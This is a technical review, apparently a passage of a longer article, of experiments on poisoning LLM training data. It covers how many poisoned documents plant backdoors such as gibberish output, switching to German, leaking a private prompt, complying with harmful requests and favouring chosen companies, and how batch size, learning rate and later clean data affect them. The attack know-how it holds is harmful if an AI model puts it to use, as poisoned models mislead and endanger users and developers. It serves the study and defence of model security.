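A single exponent g describes the whole dose-response curve only if a larger corpus multiplies the dose needed for each level of response by the same factor. The larger corpus may instead make the curve less steep. Wei and colleagues describe this pattern in their results, with memorization rising more slowly as copies are added to a corpus of 500 billion tokens. In that case, g can depend on the level of recall at which the corpora are compared. For example, recall might start at zero with one copy and rise with each doubling of the count by 10 points in one corpus and by 5 points in a corpus five times larger. Reaching 10 points would take 2 copies in the smaller corpus and 4 in the larger, so g would be 0.43. Reaching 40 points would take 16 copies and 256 copies, so g would be 1.72.

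The threshold can also depend on how memorization is measured. Wei and colleagues tested *Hubble*'s 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 100 billion tokens, for memorization of Wikipedia passages. They detected it at 4 copies using loss, but not until 16 copies using word-for-word reproduction. If one team used loss in a small corpus and another used reproduction in a large one, their thresholds would differ fourfold even if dilution had no effect.

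The exponent can also change with the dose. Gu and colleagues mixed biographies into web text and measured how long a 70-million-parameter model had to train to reach a set accuracy. When biographies made up more than 40% of the tokens, the required training grew roughly in proportion to the inverse of their share. Halving the share doubled the training, so the model still saw each biography about the same number of times, and g was near 0. At lower shares, the required training grew faster. If it grows as the inverse share to the power k, then

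g = 1 − 1/k

so g is 0 when k is 1, 0.5 when k is 2, and close to 1 when k is large. At the lowest shares, the growth was exponential or faster, which pushes g towards 1. With biographies at 20% of the tokens, the model had learned almost none of them even after seeing each one about 3,000 times.

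## The 2025 experiments with a fixed number of poisoned documents

Before October 2025, researchers who poisoned pretraining data usually set the dose as a percentage of the corpus. Souly and colleagues took their main backdoor from a study that had poisoned 0.1%. If an attack always needs 0.1%, an attacker whose documents average 1,680 tokens must supply about 7,100 documents for a corpus of 12 billion tokens, 155,000 for 260 billion, and almost 9 million for the 15 trillion tokens of Llama 3. The largest models would then be the safest, because hardly anyone could get that much text into the training data.

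Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, instead kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the size of the corpus.

### Seventy-two models

The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch. They trained each size on a compute-optimal amount of data, and also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount.

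| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of the corpus in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6, 12 and 24 billion | 0.0070%, 0.0035% and 0.0018% |
| 2 billion | 20, 40 and 80 billion | 0.0021%, 0.0011% and 0.0005% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

For each of these eight combinations, the researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They trained three models with different random seeds at each dose, for 72 models in all. The share of the corpus made up by 250 documents varies 43-fold from the top of the table to the bottom.

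Anthropic says it chose a backdoor that produces gibberish because the behaviour is easy to measure and researchers can test for it in a model that has only been pretrained. Many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write vulnerable code, only show up reliably after fine-tuning. With gibberish, the researchers could also test each model repeatedly during training, and those intermediate tests were the most informative part of the experiment.

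For each test, the models continued 300 excerpts of ordinary text, once with the trigger appended and once without. The response was the difference in average perplexity between the two sets of continuations. Without the trigger, perplexity stayed below about 50 in the smallest model and below about 30 in the others. The researchers counted an increase of 50 as a success, which was already enough to degrade the text noticeably.

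### What the three doses did

The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250 or 500. In the runs with 250 or 500, the average increase in perplexity at the end of training was above 200.

These results are hard to explain if only the poisoned share matters. In the 6-billion-token corpus, 100 documents made up 0.0028% of the text and did not produce the backdoor. In the 260-billion-token corpus, 250 documents did produce it, although their share was 17 times smaller. This comparison is not decisive, because the second model had far more parameters and larger models usually learn from fewer examples. But the pattern also appeared when model size was held fixed. The 600-million-parameter model did not learn the backdoor from 100 documents in 6 billion tokens, and did learn it from 250 documents in 24 billion, a smaller share. The 2-billion-parameter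 model followed the same pattern in its smallest and largest corpora.

For a model of fixed size, the attacks' successes and failures show only that the dilution exponent g is below about 0.66. Comparing the smallest and largest compute-optimal models gives a tighter limit of about 0.30, but that limit applies to g − s rather than g, so the larger model's efficiency could be offsetting considerable dilution.

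### What the learning curves add

The repeated tests show roughly how many poisoned documents a model had processed when it began producing gibberish. The table gives approximate values for the compute-optimal models with 250 poisoned documents, read from Anthropic's published charts. The third and fourth columns are calculated from the second.

| Parameters | Training completed when perplexity began to rise | Poisoned documents processed | Tokens processed | Increase in perplexity late in training |
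|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 75% | 190 | 9 billion | 240 |
| 2 billion | 45% | 110 | 18 billion | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 55% to 60% | 140 to 150 | 80 billion | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 55% to 60% | 140 to 150 | 150 billion | 400 to 500 |

When its perplexity began to rise, the largest model had processed almost 17 times as much text as the smallest had at the same stage, but fewer poisoned documents. There is no steady trend with size, since the 2-billion-parameter model responded first. The smallest model responded last, and its final increase was only about half as large as the others'. "Near-constant" is therefore a fair description of whether the attack crossed the mark of 50, but a less accurate one of how strong the backdoor was.

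With 500 documents the curves nearly coincide. All four models began to respond after 20% to 25% of training, or about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and ended with increases between roughly 355 and 460. The agreement in timing is better evidence than the agreement in the final increases, because all four curves had saturated by the end of training.

The results also suggest that 250 documents is not the minimum. It was the middle of three doses, and the larger models began to respond somewhere between 100 and 150 documents. The runs with 100 documents may have ended just before the models began to respond. An attack with 150 might well have worked, but nobody tested one.

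To get a better limit on g, each point on a curve can serve as a small experiment of its own, with the poisoned documents and the tokens processed so far as the count and the corpus size. In all three corpora for the 600-million-parameter model, perplexity rose somewhere between 150 and 250 poisoned documents. Suppose the true values were as favourable to dilution as that range permits, with the rise at 150 documents in the smallest corpus and at 250 in the largest. With 250 documents inserted in each, the model would have processed 3.6 billion tokens in one case and 24 billion in the other, so

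g = log(250/150) / log(24/3.6) ≈ 0.27

For the 2-billion-parameter model, the rise came between about 100 and 200 documents, and the same reasoning gives an upper limit of 0.33. The curves therefore lower the limit from 0.66 to about a third.

The curves also rule out the effect found for invented biographies, where the efficiency of larger models nearly offset complete dilution. If that had happened here, quadrupling the corpus for a model of fixed size would have quadrupled the number of poisoned documents needed, and the rise would have moved far outside these ranges.

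These results cannot show whether g is exactly 0, meaning no dilution, or slightly higher, meaning mild dilution. The 600-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens began to respond after about 125 poisoned documents when the corpus held 500, and after about 190 when it held 250. It had processed about 3 billion tokens in the first case and 9 billion in the second, which gives a g of about 0.37, a little above the ceiling just calculated. The same comparison gives about 0.17 for the 13-billion-parameter model and about −0.2 for the 2-billion one. These estimates vary widely, and the charts they come from average only three runs each. Souly and colleagues note that the match between curves improves as models grow. A model partway through a run also has a different learning rate from one at the end of a shorter run, so the two are not quite equivalent.

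If g were 0.3 rather than 0, poisoning an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens instead of a compute-optimal corpus would take about 1,000 documents rather than 250. The increase would matter little to an attacker, but anyone who takes the figure of 250 literally would be off by a fairly large amount.

### Why a larger corpus could help the attacker

If an attack needs roughly the same few hundred documents however large the corpus is, a larger corpus is easier to poison because it usually draws on more sources that outsiders can edit or publish in. Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks get easier as models scale up, whereas the percentage assumption implied that they would get harder. UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, a short announcement of the results, makes the more cautious claim that poisoning may be more feasible than people had believed.

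The argument works if developers enlarge the corpus by adding new sources, but synthetic text and licensed books give an outsider no extra opportunities to insert documents. If developers train on the same corpus several times, the model processes each poisoned document several times, so the count goes up without the attacker adding more.

Anthropic also doubts that the finding is much use to attackers. It argues that their main difficulty has always been getting chosen text into a developer's training data at all, rather than the number of documents. Defenders also have an advantage because they can inspect the data and the finished model after the attacker has committed to a method. However, a filter that would have been adequate against 155,000 documents may not be adequate against 250. Removing 99% of 155,000 documents would leave 1,550, still six times the number that worked here. If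 an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data, a defence has to catch nearly all of them or make the rest harmless in some other way.

### A trigger with no competition

Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the study had undermined some conventional wisdom in the AI sector. On the discussion site Hacker News, some readers thought the result should not have surprised anyone. LudwigNagasena pointed out that 100 to 200 good examples are enough to fine-tune even the largest models. Another user objected that fine-tuning uses only those examples, whereas the study's models had also trained on a great deal of other text. A third replied that none of the other text contained the trigger. SoftTalker likewise argued that the size of the training set should not matter if the trigger appears only in the attacker's documents.

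This is probably a large part of the true explanation. Training on an ordinary web page adjusts the model's predictions for the text on that page, so a page without the trigger does not directly correct what the model predicts after the trigger. Clean text can still weaken the backdoor by changing parameters that the backdoor happens to use, but this is less direct than training on a thousand pages that show the trigger followed by normal prose.

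The explanation also limits how far the result applies. Another Hacker News user, sfink, described the result as a finding about "non-contended poisoning" and asked how many more documents an attacker would need when the real data supports a different answer. The results from the 72 models can't answer that question. An attack on a common word or a well-documented fact would face competing evidence that grows with the corpus, so the number of poisoned documents needed might well grow too.

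A fine-tuning study offers some evidence for this. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, tried to shift a model's attitude towards a person, country or religion without using a trigger. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on 4,000 and 6,000, and they concluded that the percentage matters rather than the count. A commenter on their post suggested that the two results are compatible, because in this attack every clean example shows the model behaving normally and so counteracts the poison.

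The commenter's reasoning is sound, but the comparison is weak support for it. The comparison doubles the number of poisoned examples while keeping their share at 40%, and the results would also be equal if 2,000 examples had already saturated the effect. A better test would keep 2,000 poisoned examples and vary the number of clean ones. Draganov and colleagues report something closer to this. When potent poisoned examples made up half of a dataset, they had no effect if the other half was clean, but they did have an effect if the other half was much weaker poisoned examples.

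Clean data can sometimes strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a small fine-tuning set of poisoned examples could fail on its own but produce a reliable backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples helped the model learn which feature of the prompt went with the unusual behaviour. This means g could be negative over some range.

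There is also a mathematical treatment, though it explains less than it might seem to. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyse a classifier that sorts points into two groups. An attacker shifts a fraction π of one group's points in a chosen direction, which plays the part of the trigger, and labels them as members of the other group. The question is how large the shift, α, must be for the attack to reach a given success rate. A linear classifier requires

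α ∝ π^(−1/2)

while a classifier that can adapt one of its features to the data requires only

α ∝ π^(−1/4)

If the attacker cuts the poisoned fraction a hundredfold, the trigger has to become 10 times stronger in the first case and about 3.2 times stronger in the second. Seddik and Seddik describe this as consistent with the near-constant count in language models. It suggests why a tiny fraction can be enough when the trigger is conspicuous. But neither formula includes the number of poisoned samples, because the analysis assumes unlimited data, so the theory does not show that success depends on count rather than fraction. If the trigger's strength stays fixed, as it did in the 2025 experiments, this classifier becomes harder to poison as the fraction falls.

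### How far the figure of 250 carries

Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant, because the model only has to stop predicting sensible text. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for more complex behaviours, such as inserting flaws into code or bypassing safety training, which earlier work had found harder to plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that the result makes poisoning through the data supply more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data.

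Later experiments suggest that the caution was justified. In *SilentCall* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, in 161 runs to plant a backdoor in its behavior as an agent. They varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and clean ones from 795 to 3,181, and counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered prompts. The outcome again depended on the number of poisoned examples, but no run with fewer than 750 succeeded, whatever the amount of clean data, and success became common only at about 1,000. Near that boundary, the result depended on the random seed. An absolute count can therefore be the right way to measure a dose even when the number needed is not 250.

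Hu and colleagues, a group that includes two researchers from the 2025 study, ran pretraining experiments that tested a harder behaviour at the end of a full training process. Their 250 short documents had no effect. Their runs with 2,500 documents allow a fairer comparison, since these contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 longer documents of the earlier study. In a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the trigger in these runs produced the planted command on only 1.4% of prompts, even though a prompt counted as a success if any one of 32 attempts worked. In the smaller models, the rate was at most 0.1%.

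At similar doses in tokens, one backdoor worked reliably and the other had almost no effect. The researchers measured different behaviours at different stages, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters more. Souly and colleagues did not put their 72 models through post-training, and they list whether such backdoors would survive it as an open question. In their smaller tests on other models, which used a different backdoor, further tuning against that backdoor removed most of its effect. The main experiment therefore shows that 250 documents can plant a behaviour in a base model, but not whether a user of the finished assistant would ever encounter it.

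Draganov and colleagues argue that the field cannot predict the smallest sufficient dose for a given behaviour. They suggest that researchers first agree on how to measure the amount of poison and the difficulty of the behaviour it is meant to teach, and then test whether harder behaviours need more poison. One reader objected that difficulty also depends on the model. A model incapable of some elaborate deception will not carry it out however many documents it is trained on, but a more capable model might learn it easily. If so, even a reliable threshold from a 13-billion-parameter model could be too high for a larger one.

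The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models, but the gap in training tokens per parameter may be a greater source of uncertainty about scale. The doubled corpora, which provide the direct evidence on dilution, reached only 40 tokens per parameter, compared with nearly 1,900 for Llama 3 8B. Training the 600-million-parameter model on a trillion tokens with 250 poisoned documents would come close to Llama's ratio and take less than a fifth of the compute of one 13-billion-parameter run.

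## How batches, learning rate and later clean data change the number of poisoned documents needed

In the 72 from-scratch runs, the poisoned documents were always spread randomly throughout training. To test whether the number needed depends on how they are distributed, Souly and colleagues ran experiments that took less compute, using existing models. They resumed pretraining Pythia 6.9B from saved checkpoints and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

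Pythia's checkpoints include the state of the optimizer, so a resumed run closely follows the original one. The researchers kept Pythia's batch size of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens and planted a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. Switching languages is harder than producing gibberish because the text still has to make sense. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers would be closer to a real threat, but a base model has not yet learned to refuse and would continue a harmful text with or without the trigger.

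### Poisoned samples and poisoned updates

For 100 steps starting about halfway through Pythia's training, the researchers varied the share of poisoned samples in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often a poisoned batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth step). At a given share, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned samples processed, whether or not clean batches came in between.

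When poisoned samples made up a larger share of each batch, the model needed more of them in total to reach the same success rate. Souly and colleagues suggest this is because a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, and a batch with more poisoned samples uses more of them in a single step.

| Share of the batch that is poisoned | Poisoned samples per batch | Steps needed to process about 1,000 of them |
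|---|---|---|
| 10% | 102 | 10 |
| 25% | 256 | 4 |
| 50% | 512 | 2 |

"Successive" cannot mean uninterrupted here, since four clean batches between poisoned ones did no harm.

Denser batches only slightly reduced the number of steps needed. Raising the share of poisoned samples in a batch from 10% to 50% puts five times as many into each step, so the model would have needed a fifth as many steps if only the number of samples mattered. At these densities, the number of poisoned steps is probably a better measure of the dose than the number of poisoned samples.

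A similar effect occurs in ordinary training. Beyond the critical batch size, the number of steps needed to reach a given loss falls much more slowly than the batch grows (*How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, 2026). *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that for OLMo models this size is near zero at the start of training, rises quickly and then levels off. Samples in one batch all act on the same version of the model, and much of what they contribute overlaps. Poisoned samples may overlap more than most because they all teach the same behaviour.

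This is unlikely to have affected the from-scratch runs. A few hundred documents scattered over thousands of batches rarely share a batch, so the number of documents and the number of poisoned steps are nearly equal. Souly and colleagues expect the same of realistic attacks. Because the two numbers are so close in the from-scratch runs, those runs cannot show which one matters.

A direct test would insert the same 1,000 poisoned samples in every run but spread them over 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 steps. The runs would need the same batch size, learning rate and length, and similar amounts of clean training after the poison. Attack success should be similar across runs if it depends on the number of poisoned samples, but should rise as the samples spread out if it depends on the number of steps containing poison.

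Two fine-tuning studies come close to this test, with opposite results. In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in three small models that summarize computer code. With 10 poisoned samples among 10,000, the average attack success rate fell from over 80% at a batch size of 1 to under 5% at 32. They suggest that larger batches leave fewer updates containing poison and that clean samples in the same batch dilute the update. Dilution is the likelier cause, since at a batch size of 32 a poisoned sample contributes only about a thirty-second of the update for its batch. The number of poisoned updates can't explain much of the drop, because 10 samples scattered over 313 batches will nearly always land in 9 or 10 different ones. Larger batches also meant fewer updates in total, and one of the models barely learned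 the ordinary task at a batch size of 32.

Clarke and colleagues found that small batches prevented a backdoor when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples. The backdoor never appeared at batch sizes of 16, 32 or 64, although these runs took 2 to 16 times as many steps as those with larger batches. It appeared in one of three runs at a batch size of 128 and in all three at 256, though one of those reached only 2%. The poison was unusually indirect, consisting of number sequences written by a model told to answer in German. Each sample's signal may be so faint that an update needs several samples for it to stand out from the noise. If so, spreading poison over more steps helps the attack when each sample teaches the behaviour clearly, but hinders it when the signal is this weak.

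### Clean data before and after the poison

Souly and colleagues tested whether a model becomes harder to poison after it has processed more clean text. They took Pythia checkpoints from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of a 143,000-step run (about 73, 149 and 298 billion tokens) and trained each on up to ten entirely poisoned batches at the same low learning rate. Poisoning had a high success rate on all three after four batches. Roughly the same number was enough at each checkpoint's original learning rate, although the results were noisier at the earliest checkpoint, where that rate was highest.

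Four times as much clean text before the poison gave no visible protection, but clean text after it weakened the backdoor. The researchers trained on five poisoned batches at the last checkpoint, then finished Pythia's original schedule with 995 clean steps. The attack's success declined roughly logarithmically, so each doubling of the clean training reduced it by about the same amount. The backdoor also became more precise, as the model quickly stopped responding to phrases that merely resembled the trigger.

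How fast a backdoor decayed also depended on how the poison had been inserted. Starting from the halfway checkpoint, the researchers poisoned the model using three combinations of density and spacing until the success rate was close to 100%, then trained on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The three backdoors faded at different rates, and one that dropped faster than another at first was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The success rate straight after poisoning is therefore a poor predictor of how long a backdoor will last. Three combinations are too few to show what makes a backdoor durable, and the researchers do not claim to know.

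These clean periods are also short. A model poisoned halfway through Pythia's training would have 72,000 steps left, 24 times as many as 3,000. When poison is spread evenly through a corpus, the model keeps seeing new poisoned samples, which offset the decay. If the number of poisoned samples is fixed, a larger corpus lengthens the clean stretches between them. This could weaken the poison's effect even if clean text seen beforehand makes no difference.

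Training directed at the unwanted behaviour reduced it much faster. Because German stood in for harmful output, Souly and colleagues simulated alignment training with German questions and English answers. In Pythia, 2,000 of these examples brought the attack's success rate close to zero within 250 steps, whether or not the researchers had first trained the model to follow instructions. In two GPT-3.5 models fine-tuned with 90 and 180 poisoned samples among 10,000, about 100 examples cut the success rate to below 30% but not to zero.

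This is encouraging for developers, but the test was easy. The researchers knew the backdoor involved German and chose their examples accordingly, while a developer facing an unknown backdoor would have to hope that ordinary safety training happened to cover it.

### A hundred times more clean data in fine-tuning

The Llama backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. For a given number of poisoned samples, its success barely changed as the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 samples. Souly and colleagues mixed the poisoned samples in at random, trained for one pass in batches of 32, and repeated each setting five times.

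For each poisoned sample, the researchers added one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal, and they filled the rest of the dataset with harmless instructions. The hundredfold increase in clean data therefore consisted of text unrelated to harmful requests. Thousands of extra refusals might have weakened the backdoor more, but this design doesn't test that.

The Llama results also count against a strict version of the gradient-step hypothesis. Training on the smallest dataset takes only about 31 updates. By the researchers' fitted formula, 80% success there takes 30 poisoned samples, which random shuffling would spread across about 19 updates. For the largest dataset, the formula gives 34 samples, nearly all in separate updates. If only the number of poisoned updates mattered, the smallest dataset should have needed more samples than the largest, unless dilution in the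 larger dataset happened to offset the difference.

For GPT-3.5, the researchers again used the backdoor that switches to German, with a batch size of 1, so each update used a single sample. Success passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples. The dilution exponent g is therefore at most about 0.13, its value if the smallest dataset needed 50 poisoned samples and the largest needed 90. The researchers ran some settings only once. The backdoor for harmful requests took more poisoned samples in GPT-3.5 than in Llama, and OpenAI does not disclose enough about its fine-tuning service to explain why.

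Wang and colleagues kept the number of poisoned samples at 20 while increasing the size of the dataset. With a fixed trigger and a batch size of 1, the backdoor in the code model CodeT5 worked on more than 70% of triggered inputs for datasets of 100,000 to 300,000 samples, but on only about 2% for a dataset of 454,451. The number of poisoned updates also stayed the same, so neither number can explain the drop. Twenty samples was probably close to the threshold, where adding a little more clean data can make a large difference. Chance may also have contributed, since results for another type of trigger rose and fell erratically as the dataset grew.

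The CodeT5 results are also evidence against the view that only the proportion of poisoned samples matters. One poisoned sample in 10,000 had no effect, while 20 in 200,000, the same proportion, produced a working backdoor.

### Learning rate and the position of the poison

The learning rate controls how far each update moves the parameters, so a higher rate lets a model learn more from each poisoned sample. Souly and colleagues tested this in GPT-3.5 with 1,000 samples in total. When they raised the service's learning-rate multiplier from 1 to 16, the number of poisoned samples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. This 4.5-fold change is much larger than any effect of adding a hundred times more clean data. The number needed was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the learning rate. Llama showed the same tendency.

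A threshold such as 250 documents therefore applies to a particular learning rate as well as a particular backdoor. This complicates comparisons between model sizes, because developers usually train larger models at lower rates. The lower rate could hide some of larger models' advantage in learning from few examples.

The position of the poisoned samples also mattered. In Llama, spreading them through the dataset worked best. Placing them all at the end worked well with 100 or more samples, but not with 20. Placing them all at the beginning was mostly ineffective because the clean training that followed eroded the backdoor. After 100,000 clean samples, attack success was near zero regardless of the number of poisoned samples.

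In one odd exception, twenty poisoned samples were enough to leave a backdoor when they came first, but not when they came last. Since only the order differed, Souly and colleagues infer that fine-tuning on harmless instructions makes this backdoor harder to plant afterwards, though they have no good explanation for why. In support of this inference, poisoning at the end took fewer poisoned samples when the dataset had 1,000 samples instead of 10,000.

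This seems to conflict with the Pythia checkpoints, where earlier clean data made no difference. But Pythia's four poisoned batches contained 4,096 poisoned samples, enough to overcome resistance that appears with 20 samples. The clean data also differed, and more web text may change a base model less than thousands of harmless instructions change an assistant that already refuses harmful requests.

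These Llama runs used a constant learning rate. When the researchers let it fall steadily towards zero, poison placed at the end of training largely failed, while poison spread through the dataset worked about as well as before. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) reports a similar pattern for canaries in fine-tuning. In one model with a decaying learning rate, moving a canary's last appearances from about 50% to 95% of the way through training made the model memorize it less strongly. Poison seen late in training has less time to fade, but a decaying learning rate also reduces its effect on the parameters.

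### Fitting a formula to the results

Souly and colleagues also looked for equations that predict the attack success rate (ASR) from the number of poisoned samples, β, and the size of the dataset, n. They used symbolic regression, in which a program tries many combinations of basic operations and keeps simple formulas that match the data. It produced these three:

Llama fine-tuning: ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

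GPT-3.5 fine-tuning: ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Pythia pretraining: ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^β)

Take 30 poisoned samples in a Llama dataset of 1,000. Raising 0.86 to the power 30 gives 0.0108, and 1,000 to the power −0.0108 is 0.928. Multiplying by 0.86 gives a success rate of 80%. The weak dependence on dataset size is easier to see after taking logarithms:

log(0.86/ASR) = 0.86^β × log n

The left side is the gap between the success rate and its ceiling of 86%. Each extra poisoned sample reduces this gap by 14%. Increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 samples multiplies log n by only 5/3, and about 3.4 extra poisoned samples offset that. In general, the number needed grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of n.

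The GPT-3.5 formula has the same structure but fits the reported thresholds poorly. It predicts 80% success at about 32 poisoned samples for the smallest dataset and 37 for the largest, while the measured range is 50 to 90. Rounding may explain the gap, since using 0.94 instead of 0.9 would raise the predictions to about 54 and 63.

The Pythia formula does not contain n. It only makes sense if β counts entirely poisoned batches rather than samples. On that reading, it predicts success rates of 14%, 48%, 76%, 90% and 96% after one to five batches, which agrees with the checkpoint test, where four batches were enough. But that test varied the amount of clean text before the poison, so the missing n does not mean that clean text afterwards has no effect.

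Other equations would also fit, and Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different results or permitted operations could have produced different ones. Their selection rule also favoured formulas that include dataset size, which may partly explain why the fine-tuning equations depend slightly on it. For Llama, a power law through the same two thresholds would almost match the published formula between 1,000 and 100,000 samples, but at a billion samples it would predict a threshold of about 42 poisoned samples instead of 38.

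## Poisoning experiments that set the dose as a share of tokens

The gibberish backdoor in the 72-model experiment came from an earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), which measured poison as a percentage of tokens. The researchers tested whether someone who controlled 0.1% of a pretraining corpus could change how the finished chatbot behaves. They trained models with 604 million and 1, 2, 4 and 7 billion parameters, all on 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% was always 100 million tokens. They then turned each model into a chatbot with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

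The researchers tried four behaviours, each in its own set of models.

| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Measure after post-training | Result at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Answers with a perplexity above 100 | Up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating a private prompt | Yes | Most text leaked in repeated attempts | More than a handcrafted attack extracts from clean models, except at 604 million parameters |
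| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | Unsafe answers | No consistent difference from clean models |
| Favouring a chosen product or a false fact | No | Comparisons in which the planted answer is likelier | Consistent shift towards the planted answer |

Three of the four therefore survived by Zhang and colleagues' lenient standard, which counted any measurable difference from a clean model as persistence. The trigger for harmful requests still had an effect, but it mostly made the answers incoherent. The researchers suspect that their models, trained on about 5% of the data in a full run, were too weak to learn such a complex pattern, in which case the failure was due more to the models than to the dose.

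### One corpus size, four doses

For the gibberish backdoor, the researchers also trained models of every size at 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001%. The backdoor clearly survived post-training at 0.001% and above, and 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%.

The smallest dose that clearly worked was 1 million tokens, and the next dose down was 100,000. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents (420,000 tokens) were enough and 100 documents (168,000 tokens) were not. Both totals fall between those two doses, so the studies are compatible, even though one is known for a percentage and the other for a count. The agreement is only approximate, because the earlier study tested finished chatbots and Souly and colleagues tested base models.

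Every corpus was the same size, so the result is consistent with either a fixed count of 1 million poisoned tokens or a fixed share of 0.001%. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, that share would be 150 million tokens.

The design can measure the effect of model size at a fixed dose. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models leaked more of their prompts, but saw no clear pattern for the other behaviours. The doses for gibberish were tenfold apart, so the experiment could easily have missed a threshold that fell severalfold as models grew. The smallest model also received about 166 training tokens per parameter and the largest about 14, which may have hidden some of the larger models' advantage.

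Bordt and Pawelczyk included two of these backdoors among the ten experiments in their shared run. They poisoned 0.1% of 210 billion tokens to make the model repeat its prompt and 0.01% to make it produce gibberish. Both backdoors worked in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which otherwise behaved like its clean counterpart. The prompt-repeating backdoor also worked in a 179-million-parameter model, well below the smallest size in the original study.

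This confirms that the backdoors can be planted in a newer model, but it doesn't test whether the count or the proportion of poisoned data determines success. The gibberish dose was 21 million tokens, which exceeds both the 1 million that should be enough if count matters and the 2.1 million that should be enough if proportion does. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested the models straight after pretraining, so their results don't show whether the backdoors would have persisted after that.

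### A planted preference in five corpora

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used about 40 training tokens per parameter, so the corpus grew with the model. They tried to make models favour one company over a rival, using a pair of carmakers, a pair of aircraft makers and a pair of vaccine makers. They trained separate models for each pair at each dose, then measured how often the models assigned the planted preference a higher probability than the same text with the names swapped, across 20 held-out comparisons.

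The table shows the increase in that preference, in percentage points, over a clean model of the same size. The token counts in brackets are calculated from the number of parameters.

| Parameters | Corpus | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 3.0 (26,000) | 9.5 (260,000) | 18.6 (2.6 million) |
| 150 million | 6 billion | 4.7 (60,000) | 16.0 (600,000) | 20.1 (6 million) |
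| 260 million | 10.4 billion | 6.5 (104,000) | 15.1 (1 million) | 19.6 (10.4 million) |
| 709 million | 28.4 billion | 11.1 (284,000) | 17.6 (2.8 million) | 20.7 (28.4 million) |
| 1.3 billion | 52 billion | 11.2 (520,000) | 18.7 (5.2 million) | 19.0 (52 million) |

From the smallest model to the largest, the shift nearly quadruples at a share of 0.001% and doubles at 0.01%. Only the last column is really flat, because the response has saturated there. Graf and colleagues nevertheless describe the effect as roughly stable across model sizes, particularly at the higher shares. A stable effect would suggest that it depends on the share of poisoned tokens rather than their number, which rises twentyfold down each column.

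The number of tokens predicts the shift much better than their share of the corpus does. About 260,000 tokens shifted the smallest model by 9.5 points, and 284,000 shifted the 709-million-parameter model by 11.1, although they made up only a tenth as large a share of its corpus. At 2.6 and 2.8 million tokens, the same two models shifted by 18.6 and 17.6 points.

These comparisons can also be put as an exponent. Suppose the response rises evenly with the logarithm of the dose between the tested doses. The smallest model would then need about 400,000 tokens to shift by 11.2 points, and the largest needed 520,000. Their corpora differ twentyfold, so

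g − s = log(520,000/400,000) / log 20 ≈ 0.09

If the effect depended on share alone, the largest model would have needed 8 million tokens. The estimate is rough. The same calculation for the 150-million- and 1.3-billion-parameter models gives about 0.6 at a shift of 16 points. With 20 held-out comparisons per pair of companies, differences of a point or two mean little.

The full table is therefore evidence against the idea that poisoning needs a fixed share of tokens when models and corpora grow together. Dilution could still have an effect that the efficiency of larger models offsets, as with the invented biographies. Training the 65-million-parameter model on all 52 billion tokens would help settle this, and would take about a twentieth of the compute of the largest run, which took only around nine hours on four H100 nodes.

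Repetition may also contribute to the plateau near 20 points. Each dose consisted of 40 short texts, repeated until they filled the chosen share of tokens. At roughly 50 tokens per text, each text appeared about 13 times at the lowest dose in the smallest model and about 26,000 times at the highest dose in the largest. Another ten thousand copies of the same wording probably teach a model very little about comparisons it has never seen.

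### Beliefs that ordinary text contradicts

The clean models chose the planted preference between two companies 52% to 55% of the time, so their training data hardly favored either one, even though ordinary web text discusses both. The experiment is therefore a weak test of contested poisoning, since planting the preference is closer to filling a gap than to overturning a well-supported belief.

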